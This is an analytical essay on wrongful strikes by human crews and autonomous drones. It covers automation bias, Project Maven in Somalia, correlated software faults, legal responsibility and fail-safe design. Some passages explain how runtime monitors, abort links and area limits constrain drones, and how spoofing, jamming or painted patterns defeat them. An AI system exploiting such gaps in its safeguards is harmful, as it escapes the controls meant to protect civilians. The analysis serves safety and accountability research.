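In "signature strikes", the military selects people by their behaviour without knowing who they are, and sometimes doesn't know whom it has killed. In the CNA paper *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018) warned that AI could make targeting decisions more opaque, as these strikes had done. He thought this danger more realistic than most public fears about military AI, which he believed overlooked the many other people and checks involved in an attack.

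### When people trust the machine too much

The crew of the Vincennes ignored correct information from their Aegis system. Time reported that the leaked findings blamed the crew rather than Aegis. Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which people rely so heavily on a computer's output that they miss or dismiss evidence that it is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 may be an example, though they had little other information.

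Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the effect in a 1999 experiment. Students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was usually right and some without. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, the students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though the experimenters had told them the gauges were completely reliable.

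The students were not trained soldiers, and no lives depended on their answers. In a later experiment that came closer to targeting, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an algorithm. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew more were better at judging when to follow it. Training may therefore reduce automation bias, though neither experiment reproduced the pressure of battle.

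According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine says that commanders "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

A strike in Syria shows how hard it is to trace the influence of software output on an attack afterwards. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that searches drone footage for people, buildings and vehicles, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. A ground commander then called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said that they were farm workers on their way home. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) adds that the US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

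If Barakat is right, the software correctly found a vehicle and people wrongly judged it hostile. The published account doesn't show whether the commander trusted the alert too much or attacked for unrelated reasons.

### AI-assisted targeting in Somalia

Maven also reached a US base in Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi's analysis compared alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. People still approved these strikes. The Intercept published the analysis jointly with Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. The figures below come from a summary of it, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last row, which is derived from the first two.

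| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 39 deaths per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate accounts for the other 19.

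The change in the rate could be due to chance. The two rates represent about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). With numbers this small, a gap at least this large would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, since it was meant partly to find more targets and attack them faster. But the rules had already changed in March 2017, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities (The Intercept, 2020). This removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who then commanded US special operations in Africa, said the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, a target also had to pose a threat to the United States before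 the change, but afterwards membership of the armed group Al Shabab was enough.

The timing distorts the comparison because the looser rules applied for only about nine of the 24 months before Maven arrived, but for all 24 months afterwards. Deaths would probably have risen between the two periods even without Maven. Bot Mutiny lists two further changes that The Intercept acknowledged: lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

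The casualty records also have limits. An earlier page, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only incidents with fair evidence or official confirmation. The new analysis counts at least 104 deaths in four years, so it presumably includes weaker reports or newer information. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism also gathered much of the data from before 2019, so part of the increase could reflect a change in how researchers collected reports.

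A convincing test of AI's role would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept called it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. According to Manson's book, Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Wrong detections could plausibly cause harm, but these figures may not apply to Somalia, because Maven's developers had trained it on footage from there.

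The analysis does support the narrower claim that there is no evidence Maven made strikes in Somalia safer for civilians. A spokesperson for Palantir, which supplies the Maven software now in use, told The Intercept and Airwars that the technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the Somalia figures don't support that.

### The school in Minab

Even less is known about the cause of a 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June said the Pentagon had announced an investigation, but gave no cause and did not say whether AI had helped select the target.

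The base next to the building hit in Minab makes a targeting mistake plausible, but what kind is unknown. The attackers could have had outdated information about the building, entered the wrong coordinates, or aimed at the base and missed. Some targeting experts hope software could prevent errors like these by comparing planned targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. Without official findings, Minab can't count as evidence of either human misidentification or AI failure.

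## How machine error differs from human error

The crews in Kunduz and Kabul made mistakes that an autonomous drone could also make, such as choosing the wrong building or attacking the wrong car. Nobody has published error rates that show whether autonomous drones make such mistakes more or less often than people. We can still compare how the two kinds of error arise, spread and end, and ask which differences come with any autonomous weapon and which depend on its design. Some of the judgements in the table's last column are open to dispute.

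| | People | Autonomous drones | Inherent or a matter of design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Fear, fatigue, expectation, poor information | Wrong labels, missing conditions, false signals | Partly inherent: software feels no fear, but people choose its data and thresholds |
| Speed | Seconds to hours for a decision | Often a fraction of a second for an image | Mostly design: developers can add a delay or a request for approval |
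| Repetition | People share orders and intelligence, but react differently | Identical copies can fail together | Both: identical programs share faults, but armies can mix versions and stagger launches |
| Chance of being noticed | Colleagues may object, though often they don't | Nobody may be watching | Design |
| Ability to stop | A person can hesitate or obey a new order | Needs a radio link or a built-in rule for breaking off | Design, within the limits that jamming sets |
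| Correction afterwards | New orders and training, which spread slowly | One update can change every drone, but the cause may be hard to find | Partly inherent in neural networks |
| Responsibility | The person who fired, and sometimes the commander | Commanders, developers or testers | Inherent that nobody can punish a drone; the rest depends on law and records |

### Fear, revenge and self-preservation

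The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, argues that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". Soldiers who fear for their lives may shoot before they are sure of a target, and soldiers who have lost friends may want revenge. A robot can be built without fear or anger. Because it is expendable, it can also hold fire while the evidence about a target is poor.

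The self-preservation argument is sound for a soldier at a checkpoint but less relevant to drones, because a remote pilot is already out of danger. Remote control therefore offers much of the same benefit without letting software choose the target. The drone crews in Kabul were at no personal risk and still attacked the wrong car. Commanders can also have reasons to hurry a drone. A loitering munition with five minutes of battery left is about to be lost anyway, so an army short of drones might have the software accept a lower score as the battery runs down. That would increase the risk of attacking the wrong target, as fear does in a soldier.

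Revenge explains deliberate crimes better than it explains mistakes. Software doesn't want revenge, but the people who choose what kinds of targets it attacks may. Unlike a soldier, who can refuse an order to fire on a bus, a drone trained to attack buses will attack them. Arkin acknowledges the objection that armies may be reluctant to let robots refuse orders, and says he has answered it elsewhere.

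He also expects robots to avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that may have misled the crew of the Vincennes, and the ship's accurate radar record supports this view. But software can have an equivalent flaw. If a tracker keeps the label "armoured vehicle" once the detector has assigned it, later images that look more like a van won't stop the attack. Developers can prevent this by having the software reassess the label with each new image.

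Scharre accepts that autonomous systems may outperform people under normal conditions, but he objects that people find it hard to predict how these brittle systems will fail in other conditions. He cites a 2015 experiment with neural networks that generally identified objects as well as people did. They also labelled patterns that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Although detectors have changed a great deal since then, the example shows why a commander can't judge a detector by imagining what would confuse a soldier. People make strange mistakes too, but their officers know roughly what causes them, such as darkness or exhaustion.

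Arkin's claims are more modest than his reputation suggests. He thought robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, but "not soon and not easily", and his laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. Arkin (2015) recommended limiting such weapons to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter in Korea's demilitarised zone, and to intense wars between states, where they would be less likely to encounter civilians. He wanted soldiers to remain alongside them and supported a moratorium until researchers had established whether the benefits were real. Russia's tests over Zaporizhzhia, a city full of civilians, met few of those conditions.

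### A weapon that looks before it strikes

Another argument for autonomy compares the drone with an unguided shell rather than with a soldier. Arkin describes autonomous weapons as, in effect, mobile precision-guided munitions, and stresses that they could also decide when not to fire.

Suppose civilians come close to the target after launch in 10% of attacks. The shell endangers them every time, while a drone that detects them and breaks off in 80% of those cases endangers them in only 2% of attacks. But if the drone also selects its own target, it may attack a civilian vehicle that no gunner would have aimed at. If this happens in fewer than 8% of launches, the drone still endangers civilians less often than the shell. The vehicle detector described earlier, which picked a civilian vehicle about half the time in a district with few military ones, would endanger them far more often.

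Breaking off an attack takes much less autonomy than choosing a target. One of Arkin's examples is a smarter cruise missile that could fly to a target a person had chosen and would need only enough software to call off the strike. The argument strongly supports sensors that can stop an attack, but only weakly supports letting them start one.

### One fault in 100 drones

Suppose an army launches 100 drones, and each has a 1% chance of attacking a wrong target. The average is one wrong attack per operation. If the errors are independent, 37% of operations will have no wrong attacks and another 37% will have exactly one. Ten or more will occur about once in 13 million operations.

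Now suppose the only source of error is a fault that all 100 drones share, such as a detector that mistakes ambulances for troop carriers in falling snow. This is the extreme case of a common-cause failure. If the conditions that trigger the fault arise in 1% of operations, all the drones attack wrong targets in those operations and none do in the rest. The average is still one wrong attack per operation.

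The variance measures how widely the number of wrong attacks varies around its average:

variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *n* is the number of drones, *p* is the chance that each one errs, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two drones. *ρ* is 0 when an error by one drone makes an error by another no more likely, and 1 when either both err or neither does. The variance is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) for each drone and *ρp*(1 − *p*) for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of drones, which gives the formula. The formula assumes that every drone has the same *p* and every pair the same *ρ*.

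*ρ* is easier to interpret through the chance that a second drone errs if one has already erred, which is *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*). The table uses 100 drones and a 1% error rate, so the average is one error. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives the typical distance from that average.

| *ρ* | Chance that a second drone errs if the first has | Variance | Standard deviation |
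|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 1.97 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 50.0 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 100% | 99 | 9.9 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the variance, because 100 drones form 4,950 pairs.

Real drones probably fall between the extremes. Suppose a shared fault makes all 100 drones err in one operation in 1,000, and in every other operation each errs independently about 0.9% of the time. The average is still one wrong attack per operation, and *ρ* is about 0.1. Ten or more wrong attacks occur about once in 1,000 operations, roughly 13,000 times as often as with independent errors. The army would also find the fault hard to discover, because there is a 90% chance that it would not appear in 100 operations.

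Scharre describes a shared fault in crewed aircraft: the onboard computers of eight American F-22 fighters all shut down as the planes crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The software's developers knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed the problem. If each aircraft had had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all eight failing together would have been one in ten million billion. The account comes from a retired general's remarks on CNN. It is good evidence that identical software can fail all at once, but not that such a failure would cause wrong strikes, because the fault shut computers down instead of firing weapons.

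One drone's malfunction can also cause wrong attacks by drones that don't share the fault. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warn that a malfunction can start a chain reaction of several unintended attacks. For example, one drone might label a bus as a tank and send its position to nine others. If those drones are allowed to attack based on another drone's report, all nine may attack the bus even though their own detectors work well.

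In *UN fails to agree on 'killer robot' ban as nations pour billions*, the human-rights scholar James Dawes (2021) likens the difference between human and algorithmic error to the difference between mailing a letter and tweeting. He accepts that people also misidentify targets, but argues that if armies used one targeting algorithm across a continent, its errors could make an individual mistake like the Kabul strike seem tiny by comparison.

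The comparison is right about how easily a fault spreads, but each wrong strike, unlike a wrong label, needs a warhead within reach of the target. The damage is therefore limited by the warheads that drones in the affected area are carrying. Dawes also warns that such errors could eliminate "whole cities", but that would take far larger warheads than today's loitering munitions carry, or far more munitions than a group of them contains. Armies can limit the damage further by launching drones in smaller groups and checking each group's results before launching the next. If the 100 drones flew in ten groups of ten, the fault in the snow would then cause ten wrong attacks instead of 100.

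### Mistakes that people share

Scharre argues that people are much less likely than machines to fail together, because they are "idiosyncratic" and thousands of soldiers will hardly ever make exactly the same mistake. This is mostly right, but human errors are not independent either, because soldiers share intelligence, orders and training.

Intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla gave every crew that received it a reason to suspect the same cars. Orders can spread a mistake even more widely. Lewis reports that a shortcoming in the Tactical Directive, guidance for the international forces in Afghanistan, remained through four versions before analysts' studies led commanders to correct it. A software bug can similarly persist through several releases.

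Soldiers' errors can also be correlated, because a prejudice that many of them share can push them towards the same mistake. Heller cites an experiment in which American military cadets had to decide quickly whether a man was holding a gun or an ordinary object. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. The experiment took place in a laboratory, so it doesn't show how often soldiers make this mistake in combat.

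The variance formula applies to soldiers too. If 100 soldiers at checkpoints each had a 1% chance of wrongly shooting someone, a *ρ* of 0.05 would make the variance in the number who did so about six times as large as if their errors were independent. That *ρ* is only an illustration, and there appears to be no published estimate for either soldiers or drones.

Copies of a detector are more likely than soldiers to make the same mistake, but the difference is one of degree. Soldiers given the same false briefing will still see different things, and some will doubt the briefing, whereas copies of a detector will normally give the same answer to the same image. How similar their images are depends on where and when the army sends them.

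### Noticing and correcting mistakes

People sometimes notice one another's mistakes, as when an officer on the Vincennes suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. Lewis observes that breakdowns in military communication are common but often do no harm, because people sort out their differences over time. No one can correct a drone that is flying without a radio link, and even with a link the operator may notice a failure too late.

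Arkin suggests that robots working alongside soldiers could record what everyone did and report violations, and that their presence alone might deter some. But recordings are useful only if someone acts on them. The Pentagon took 19 days to admit its mistake in Kabul, though some of its analysts had suspected it within minutes.

Lewis's main argument is that, in practice, before anyone fires, other people have planned the operation, written the rules of engagement, gathered intelligence and chosen which weapons to send. He concludes that no soldier or weapon is truly autonomous, and that armies can reduce errors at any of these earlier steps.

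Lewis's evidence comes from Afghanistan, where analysts studied several hundred incidents and identified the main causes of civilian casualties in airstrikes, at checkpoints and in other operations. Under General Stanley McChrystal, the international force spent more surveillance time learning what normal daily life looked like. Units also placed snipers in key positions beforehand to reduce the need for artillery and bombs. The force caused fewer civilian casualties over time. Lewis attributes much of this decline to making decisions earlier, which left fewer to make under pressure. He suggests that armies could similarly adjust their operations to account for an autonomous weapon's weaknesses.

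This is a good answer to the claim that only the final decision matters, but it depends on someone knowing what the weakness is. The wider process can also fail, as it did when headquarters overlooked the no-strike list at Kunduz. An early decision helps only while it still fits the situation. The commander who sent a drone into an empty valley also decided early, and she could not change her order when the villagers came back.

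Once developers have found a fault in a drone's software, they can correct it once and copy the new version to every drone they can reach before launch, whereas an army has to train thousands of soldiers separately. But finding the fault in a neural network can be difficult. Dawes argues that when AI systems err, their makers often don't know why, and so don't know how to correct them.

A neural network designed for hospitals in Pittsburgh rated pneumonia patients as lower risk if they had asthma. The usual explanation is that these patients received more intensive care and so did better. The pattern in the data was real, but a doctor who relied on it might have sent vulnerable patients home.

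Developers can sometimes reduce a fault without fully understanding it. They could retrain the detector with pictures of ambulances in snow, or forbid its use in snow. But retraining changes many of the network's internal numbers at once, so the new version may make errors the old one did not. The developers would have to repeat their tests, and a fix released in a hurry could give every drone the same new fault.

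### The responsibility gap

Critics of autonomous weapons also argue that their errors could leave nobody to blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow says it would be unfair or meaningless to blame the developers, the commander or the machine. The developers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrong targets, the commander could not predict which ones, and a machine can't suffer punishment. Dawes similarly predicts "war crimes with no war criminals to hold accountable", because prosecutors must prove both a guilty act and a guilty mind.

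How serious this gap is depends on what counts as a guilty mind. Suppose a commander launches a drone and it destroys an ambulance. Following Heller's account of the law, there are four possibilities:

- She wanted it to attack an ambulance, which is intent.
- She knew that it was virtually certain to attack one, which is knowledge.
- She knew that it might, and launched it anyway, which is recklessness.
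- She did not suspect that it would, which makes the strike an accident or an honest mistake.

A person who acts with intent and knowledge can be guilty of a war crime. Recklessness is sometimes enough under customary international law, but the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Heller argues that an honest mistake rules out conviction, even if it was grossly negligent.

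Legally, whether the commander was reckless or made an honest mistake depends on what she knew, not on whether the drone malfunctioned. If she had read in a test report that the detector confused ambulances with troop carriers in snow, and launched in snow with ambulances nearby, she was reckless. If the report never reached her, she made an honest mistake.

Heller replies to the critics that the same gap already exists without autonomous weapons. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank has not committed a war crime, nor has the operator of a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. Their commanders would not be guilty either, because a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish a crime only if a subordinate has committed one. He argues that the important question is whether autonomous weapons will make such errors more often than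 soldiers do.

This is convincing for pure accidents, but Heller is less convincing on the "many hands" problem, the worry that so many people contribute to an autonomous weapon that each can blame the others. He imagines a drone that kills police officers because it can't distinguish their uniforms from military ones. The person who launched it didn't know this, but the programmer did and might therefore be guilty. Heller concludes that involving more people may make it easier to find someone responsible.

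The knowledge needed to foresee an indiscriminate attack can be split between the programmer and the officer who launches the drone, so that neither is reckless. The programmer may know that the detector confuses police uniforms with military ones without knowing that the drone will fly over a town full of police, while the officer knows about the police but not about the detector's flaw. An army can make this less likely by making sure that test results reach the officers who launch the weapons.

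Lewis denies that AI built for a specific task creates a gap in accountability. He argues that after a wrong strike, investigators would work up the chain of command, as they do for a guided bomb, and hold the decision-maker responsible if the fault "could have been anticipated". That is a lower standard than recklessness, because it covers people who should have foreseen a fault but didn't. Meeting it may not be enough for a war-crimes conviction, but can lead to lesser discipline, as happened after Kunduz.

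Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call Sparrow's trilemma the most important argument against killer robots, but deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. Lewis explains their reasoning by comparing a weapon to a bridge, which engineers design to withstand certain conditions. If the bridge collapses in worse ones, people may accept that nobody is to blame. On this reasoning, the question for a weapon is whether it puts civilians at less risk than a human soldier would.

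Sparrow's later article, *Robots and respect*, concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics had acknowledged. He still considers autonomous targeting wrong because he thinks it fails to respect the humanity of the people it targets. If he is right, a lower error rate would not make autonomous weapons acceptable.

### What a fair comparison would need

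The standard that Lewis takes from Simpson and Müller requires comparing risks, and an average error rate alone would not be enough to do that. The 100 drones with a shared fault have the same average error rate as 100 drones with independent errors, but they also have a 1% chance of making 100 wrong attacks at once. Blanchard and colleagues define the size of a risk by the likelihood and severity of the harm, and treat how much risk a community will accept as a separate question. People may also hold machines to a stricter standard, since Lewis notes that they tend to forgive a breach of trust more readily when a person commits it than when a machine does.

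Researchers would need the following records for both people and drones:

- every attack, including the correct ones, and every occasion on which the person or drone considered a target and held fire;
- the type of target, the number of civilians nearby, the weather and the information available;
- an independent check of who or what each strike hit, including strikes that the army considered successful;
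- the number of people killed and injured;
- the software version and launch group of each drone, or the unit and briefing of each soldier, to estimate *ρ*.

Conditions matter when comparing error rates because armies give people and drones different jobs. If drones attacked only tanks on empty roads while pilots handled targets in towns, the drones would have the lower error rate even if they were worse at identifying targets.

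Researchers would also need about 2,300 independent attacks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level. If the drones flew in groups of 100 with a *ρ* of 0.1, the bracketed factor in the variance formula would be 10.9, so researchers would need about 25,000 drone attacks.

Armies can make at least part of this comparison. Lewis says that analysts in Afghanistan sometimes used operational data to work out the risk particular weapons posed to civilians. They found that drones were more likely than crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties in that campaign, which nobody had recognised before. People still chose those drones' targets, so the finding isn't evidence about autonomous target selection, but it shows that such an analysis is possible and can reveal unexpected risks.

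No comparable figures are public for autonomous drones. There are few confirmed attacks to count, and armies have good reason to hide the conditions in which their weapons fail, because an enemy could recreate them. Blanchard and colleagues report that there is also no agreed framework for assessing the risks. Some of the data may not exist. Lewis found that armed forces often generate data without recording it or keeping it for long, and a single-use drone with no radio link usually destroys its record of what it saw when it explodes.

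## Whether autonomous drones can fail safely

Designers can try to make a drone fail-safe, meaning that a fault leads to a harmless state, even if nobody knows how often faults occur. When the wire to an old-fashioned railway signal breaks, for example, the arm moves to "danger" and the trains stop. An armed drone in flight has no equivalent harmless state, because it can't stop without coming down somewhere with its warhead.

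### Why stopping can be dangerous

If a loitering munition flying over a town detects that its camera has frozen, it can call off the attack, but it will still be carrying several kilograms of explosive. Its developers have to decide before launch what it will do next.

| Default | When it works | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fly on | The fault is brief, such as a few seconds of jamming | The fault lasts, and the drone attacks or runs out of power |
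| Return | The drone has a good position estimate and enough battery | A spoofed drone flies to the wrong place, or the enemy follows it to its crew |
| Land | There is open ground below | An armed drone ends up in a street, or the enemy captures it intact |
| Self-destruct | Nobody is within range of the fragments | The explosion kills people that the attack would have spared |
| Disarm and crash | The fuse can return to a safe state | The airframe hits someone, and the explosive stays in the wreck |

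Disarming the warhead probably prevents the most harm when a drone fails over a town. Suppose 2,000 people per square kilometre are outdoors. A warhead that endangers everyone within 10 metres would endanger 0.6 people on average, whereas an inert airframe that strikes 5 square metres of ground would hit 0.01. A disarmed drone can also still follow other defaults, such as gliding towards open ground that its operator marked before launch. But disarming requires a fuse that can be made safe again after arming, which the cheapest fuses may not allow.

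A drone's fail-safe default also depends on software that can fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, a helicopter drone, lost its radio link over Maryland. It should have returned to its airfield, but because of a software fault it flew 23 miles towards Washington and entered restricted airspace before its operators regained control. A year earlier, the US Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, over Afghanistan, and a fighter shot it down before it could leave the country. An army could hardly do the same with 100 small drones.

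### Limits on area, time and targets

An area limit stops a drone that has drifted out of its assigned area, and a time limit stops one that has found no target by the end of its mission. Spoofed satellite signals can defeat the area limit, as in the hospital example. The time limit is harder to defeat if the drone has its own clock. A cheap quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts only about 0.14 seconds in two hours. But a drone that resets its clock from satellite signals could accept a false time as well.

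Limiting search time can prevent many wrong attacks. In the earlier comparison of weapons that home in on radar, a loitering munition mistook a civilian radar for a target once every five hours on average. Cutting its search from two and a half hours to 30 minutes would reduce the chance of a wrong attack from 39% to about 10%, but more flights would end without finding a target.

Limits on area and time don't help if civilians enter the permitted area during the permitted time. A narrow target class such as "tank" then protects most civilian vehicles, but not people standing beside a tank or a crew that is surrendering. Scharre thought in 2016 that armies could already use autonomous weapons lawfully in a few settings, such as undersea or against military vehicles where there were no civilians. In those settings, many errors that would kill civilians elsewhere would lead the weapon to hit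 nothing or a military object.

### Low confidence and unfamiliar objects

Developers can also program the drone not to attack when its detector's confidence score is below a threshold. This rule could spare a vehicle half hidden by smoke, but it can't prevent a mistaken attack when the score is high.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) describes an extreme case, in which a network that reads handwritten digits was given pictures of random noise. Its average confidence that the noise was a particular digit was 91%, so a rule requiring a score of at least 0.75 would typically have let the noise through. The network is much simpler than a drone's detector, and a drone's camera seldom records pure noise, but the cause is the same as for the combine harvester described earlier.

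A separate check can estimate how unfamiliar an object is. One method stores the average features of each class in the training pictures, measures how far a new object's features are from the nearest average, and rejects the object if the distance is too great.

Researchers often test such checks by setting the threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar objects, then counting the unfamiliar objects that pass. In *VOS* (2022), Du, Wang and colleagues did this with a detector trained on 20 everyday classes, such as cars and dogs. About 71% of its detections of unfamiliar objects passed when they relied on the detector's ordinary confidence, compared with about 48% when they also trained it on artificial examples of unfamiliar features.

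The better check would help, but it would still miss many errors. The vehicle detector in the earlier example flagged 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. If the check worked as well on those vehicles as it did in the laboratory, about 18 military and 9 civilian vehicles would remain, so a third of the targets would still be civilian.

The check is weakest for objects that look most like targets. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared methods by how often they rated an unfamiliar picture as more unfamiliar than a familiar one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. On a large collection of photographs, one of the stronger methods scored about 96% when the unfamiliar pictures looked very different from the training pictures, but only about 78% when they looked similar. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) raised the lower figure to about 81%. The lower figures are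 more relevant to drones, which are more likely to mistake a harvester or an ambulance for a tank than to mistake a pond for one. All these results come from everyday photographs, and no army appears to have published comparable figures for a drone in combat.

### A simple monitor over complex software

In runtime assurance, a simple program called a monitor can overrule the drone's neural network. Nobody can test the network on every possible image, but the monitor is simple enough for developers to test. Before each dive, it might check four conditions: whether the drone is inside its area, whether its time has run out, whether the camera image has changed in the last second, and whether two separate position estimates agree. Four yes-or-no checks have only 16 possible combinations, so testers can try all of them. The monitor would catch the frozen camera from the earlier example, which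 sent the same image ten times.

Crewed aircraft provide good evidence that such monitors can work. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with software that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, the software rolls the aircraft upright and puts it into a climb. The system has saved at least ten aircraft, usually after the pilot had blacked out or become disoriented.

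A monitor can prevent crashes into the ground because an impending crash is easy to calculate from position, speed and a map. No simple calculation can determine whether a vehicle is an ambulance. A monitor that had to recognise ambulances would need its own neural network, and if its developers used the same training pictures, it could share the detector's mistakes. A monitor can therefore enforce limits that the drone can measure, but it won't correct most wrong labels. It also needs reliable inputs. If it shares a cheap computer, camera and satellite receiver with the drone's main software, one fault can disable both.

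### Abort commands and expiring permission

Developers can design an abort link in two ways. The drone can attack unless someone orders it to stop, or it can break off unless someone keeps telling it to continue. If an enemy jams the link, the drone still attacks under the first design, so only the second is fail-safe.

The second design also lets the enemy stop an attack by jamming. If jamming interrupts 60% of flights near the front, 60% of the drones are wasted. Armies turned to autonomy largely to avoid that, so commanders would be under strong pressure to disable the feature.

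A compromise is to have the drone's permission expire unless a commander renews it. Suppose the commander who sent a drone into the empty valley had to renew her permission every six minutes. Her renewals at 14:06 and 14:12 would have kept the mission going. When she heard at 14:15 that the villagers had returned, she could have let the permission lapse at 14:18, two minutes before the attack. The drone could continue through short periods of jamming, but it would never act on permission more than six minutes old. A longer period would waste fewer flights but leave more time for the situation on the ground to change.

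Jamming is only one way an enemy can deliberately trigger a drone's safe mode. If a drone never dives when it detects a person within 50 metres of its target, soldiers can protect a tank by standing beside it. If it rejects unfamiliar objects, the crew can paint a strange pattern on the tank's roof. These tricks save the target without directly endangering civilians, but each success gives the drone's owner a reason to loosen the rule. If a drone lands whenever it loses its signals, the enemy may also be able to jam it and capture its computer, code and explosive intact.

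### Self-destruction and self-deactivation

Even a drone that correctly breaks off its attack can kill someone later if its warhead remains live on the ground. Self-destruct fuses are supposed to prevent this, but older munitions show that they can fail much more often in war than in tests.

The M85, an Israeli-designed bomblet that artillery shells scatter over a target, has a backup fuse that should destroy it if it doesn't explode on impact. Its makers and users had claimed failure rates of around 1% to 2% or lower. In *M85: An Analysis of Reliability*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined places in southern Lebanon that Israel had shelled in 2006 and estimated a failure rate of about 10%.

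American mines from the 1991 Gulf War show an even larger gap. The Pentagon expected no more than one in 10,000 of its self-destructing mines to stay active, or about 12 of the nearly 118,000 it had used. The General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that a contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait had found almost 2,000 of these mines unexploded. Some may never have armed, so the number is not an exact failure rate for the self-destruct mechanism.

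A drone's electronics might be more reliable than a small mechanical fuse that an artillery shell scatters onto soft ground. But the gap between failure rates in tests and in war could matter just as much for drones. If 3,000 drones broke off their attacks, a 1% failure rate would leave 30 live warheads on the ground and a 10% rate would leave 300.

A backup can reduce that number if it works differently from the main mechanism. Self-deactivation disables a munition when it loses something it needs to work, typically battery power. A 1996 treaty on landmines requires both self-destruction and self-deactivation in anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If 10% do fail to self-destruct, self-deactivation must disable about 99% of those mines. A deactivated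 drone still contains explosive, but a child who picks it up is much less likely to set it off.

### When several safeguards fail together

Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. The following figures are only illustrative.

| Safeguard | Wrong attacks missed normally | Wrong attacks missed under spoofing and jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Area limit | 10% | 100% |
| Check for unfamiliar objects | 30% | 30% |
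| Abort link | 20% | 100% |
| All three together | 0.6% | 30% |

The bottom row multiplies the figures above it, which assumes that the safeguards fail independently within each column. When spoofing defeats the area limit and jamming defeats the abort link, the share of wrong attacks that get through becomes 50 times as large. A test without electronic warfare would show only the lower share.

Safeguards can also interact to cause an accident that none of them would have caused alone, even when each works as its developers intended. Suppose spoofing makes a drone's estimated position cross the edge of its search area. The monitor cancels the search and orders a return. The drone calculates its route from the false position and flies over a town, where its battery runs low and the self-destruct fuse sets off an explosion.

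### Whether accidents are inevitable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents of this kind are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled one, as UNIDIR explains, there is "no slack or buffer" between parts, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow added that extra safety devices can make matters worse because they create more interactions.

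UNIDIR expects at least some autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled, or to belong to larger systems that are. It cites the Chernobyl meltdown, the loss of two space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster, which all happened despite careful planning and several layers of backup. Scharre, who also follows Perrow, accepts that better design, testing and training would reduce the risk, but argues that failures are inevitable over a long enough time.

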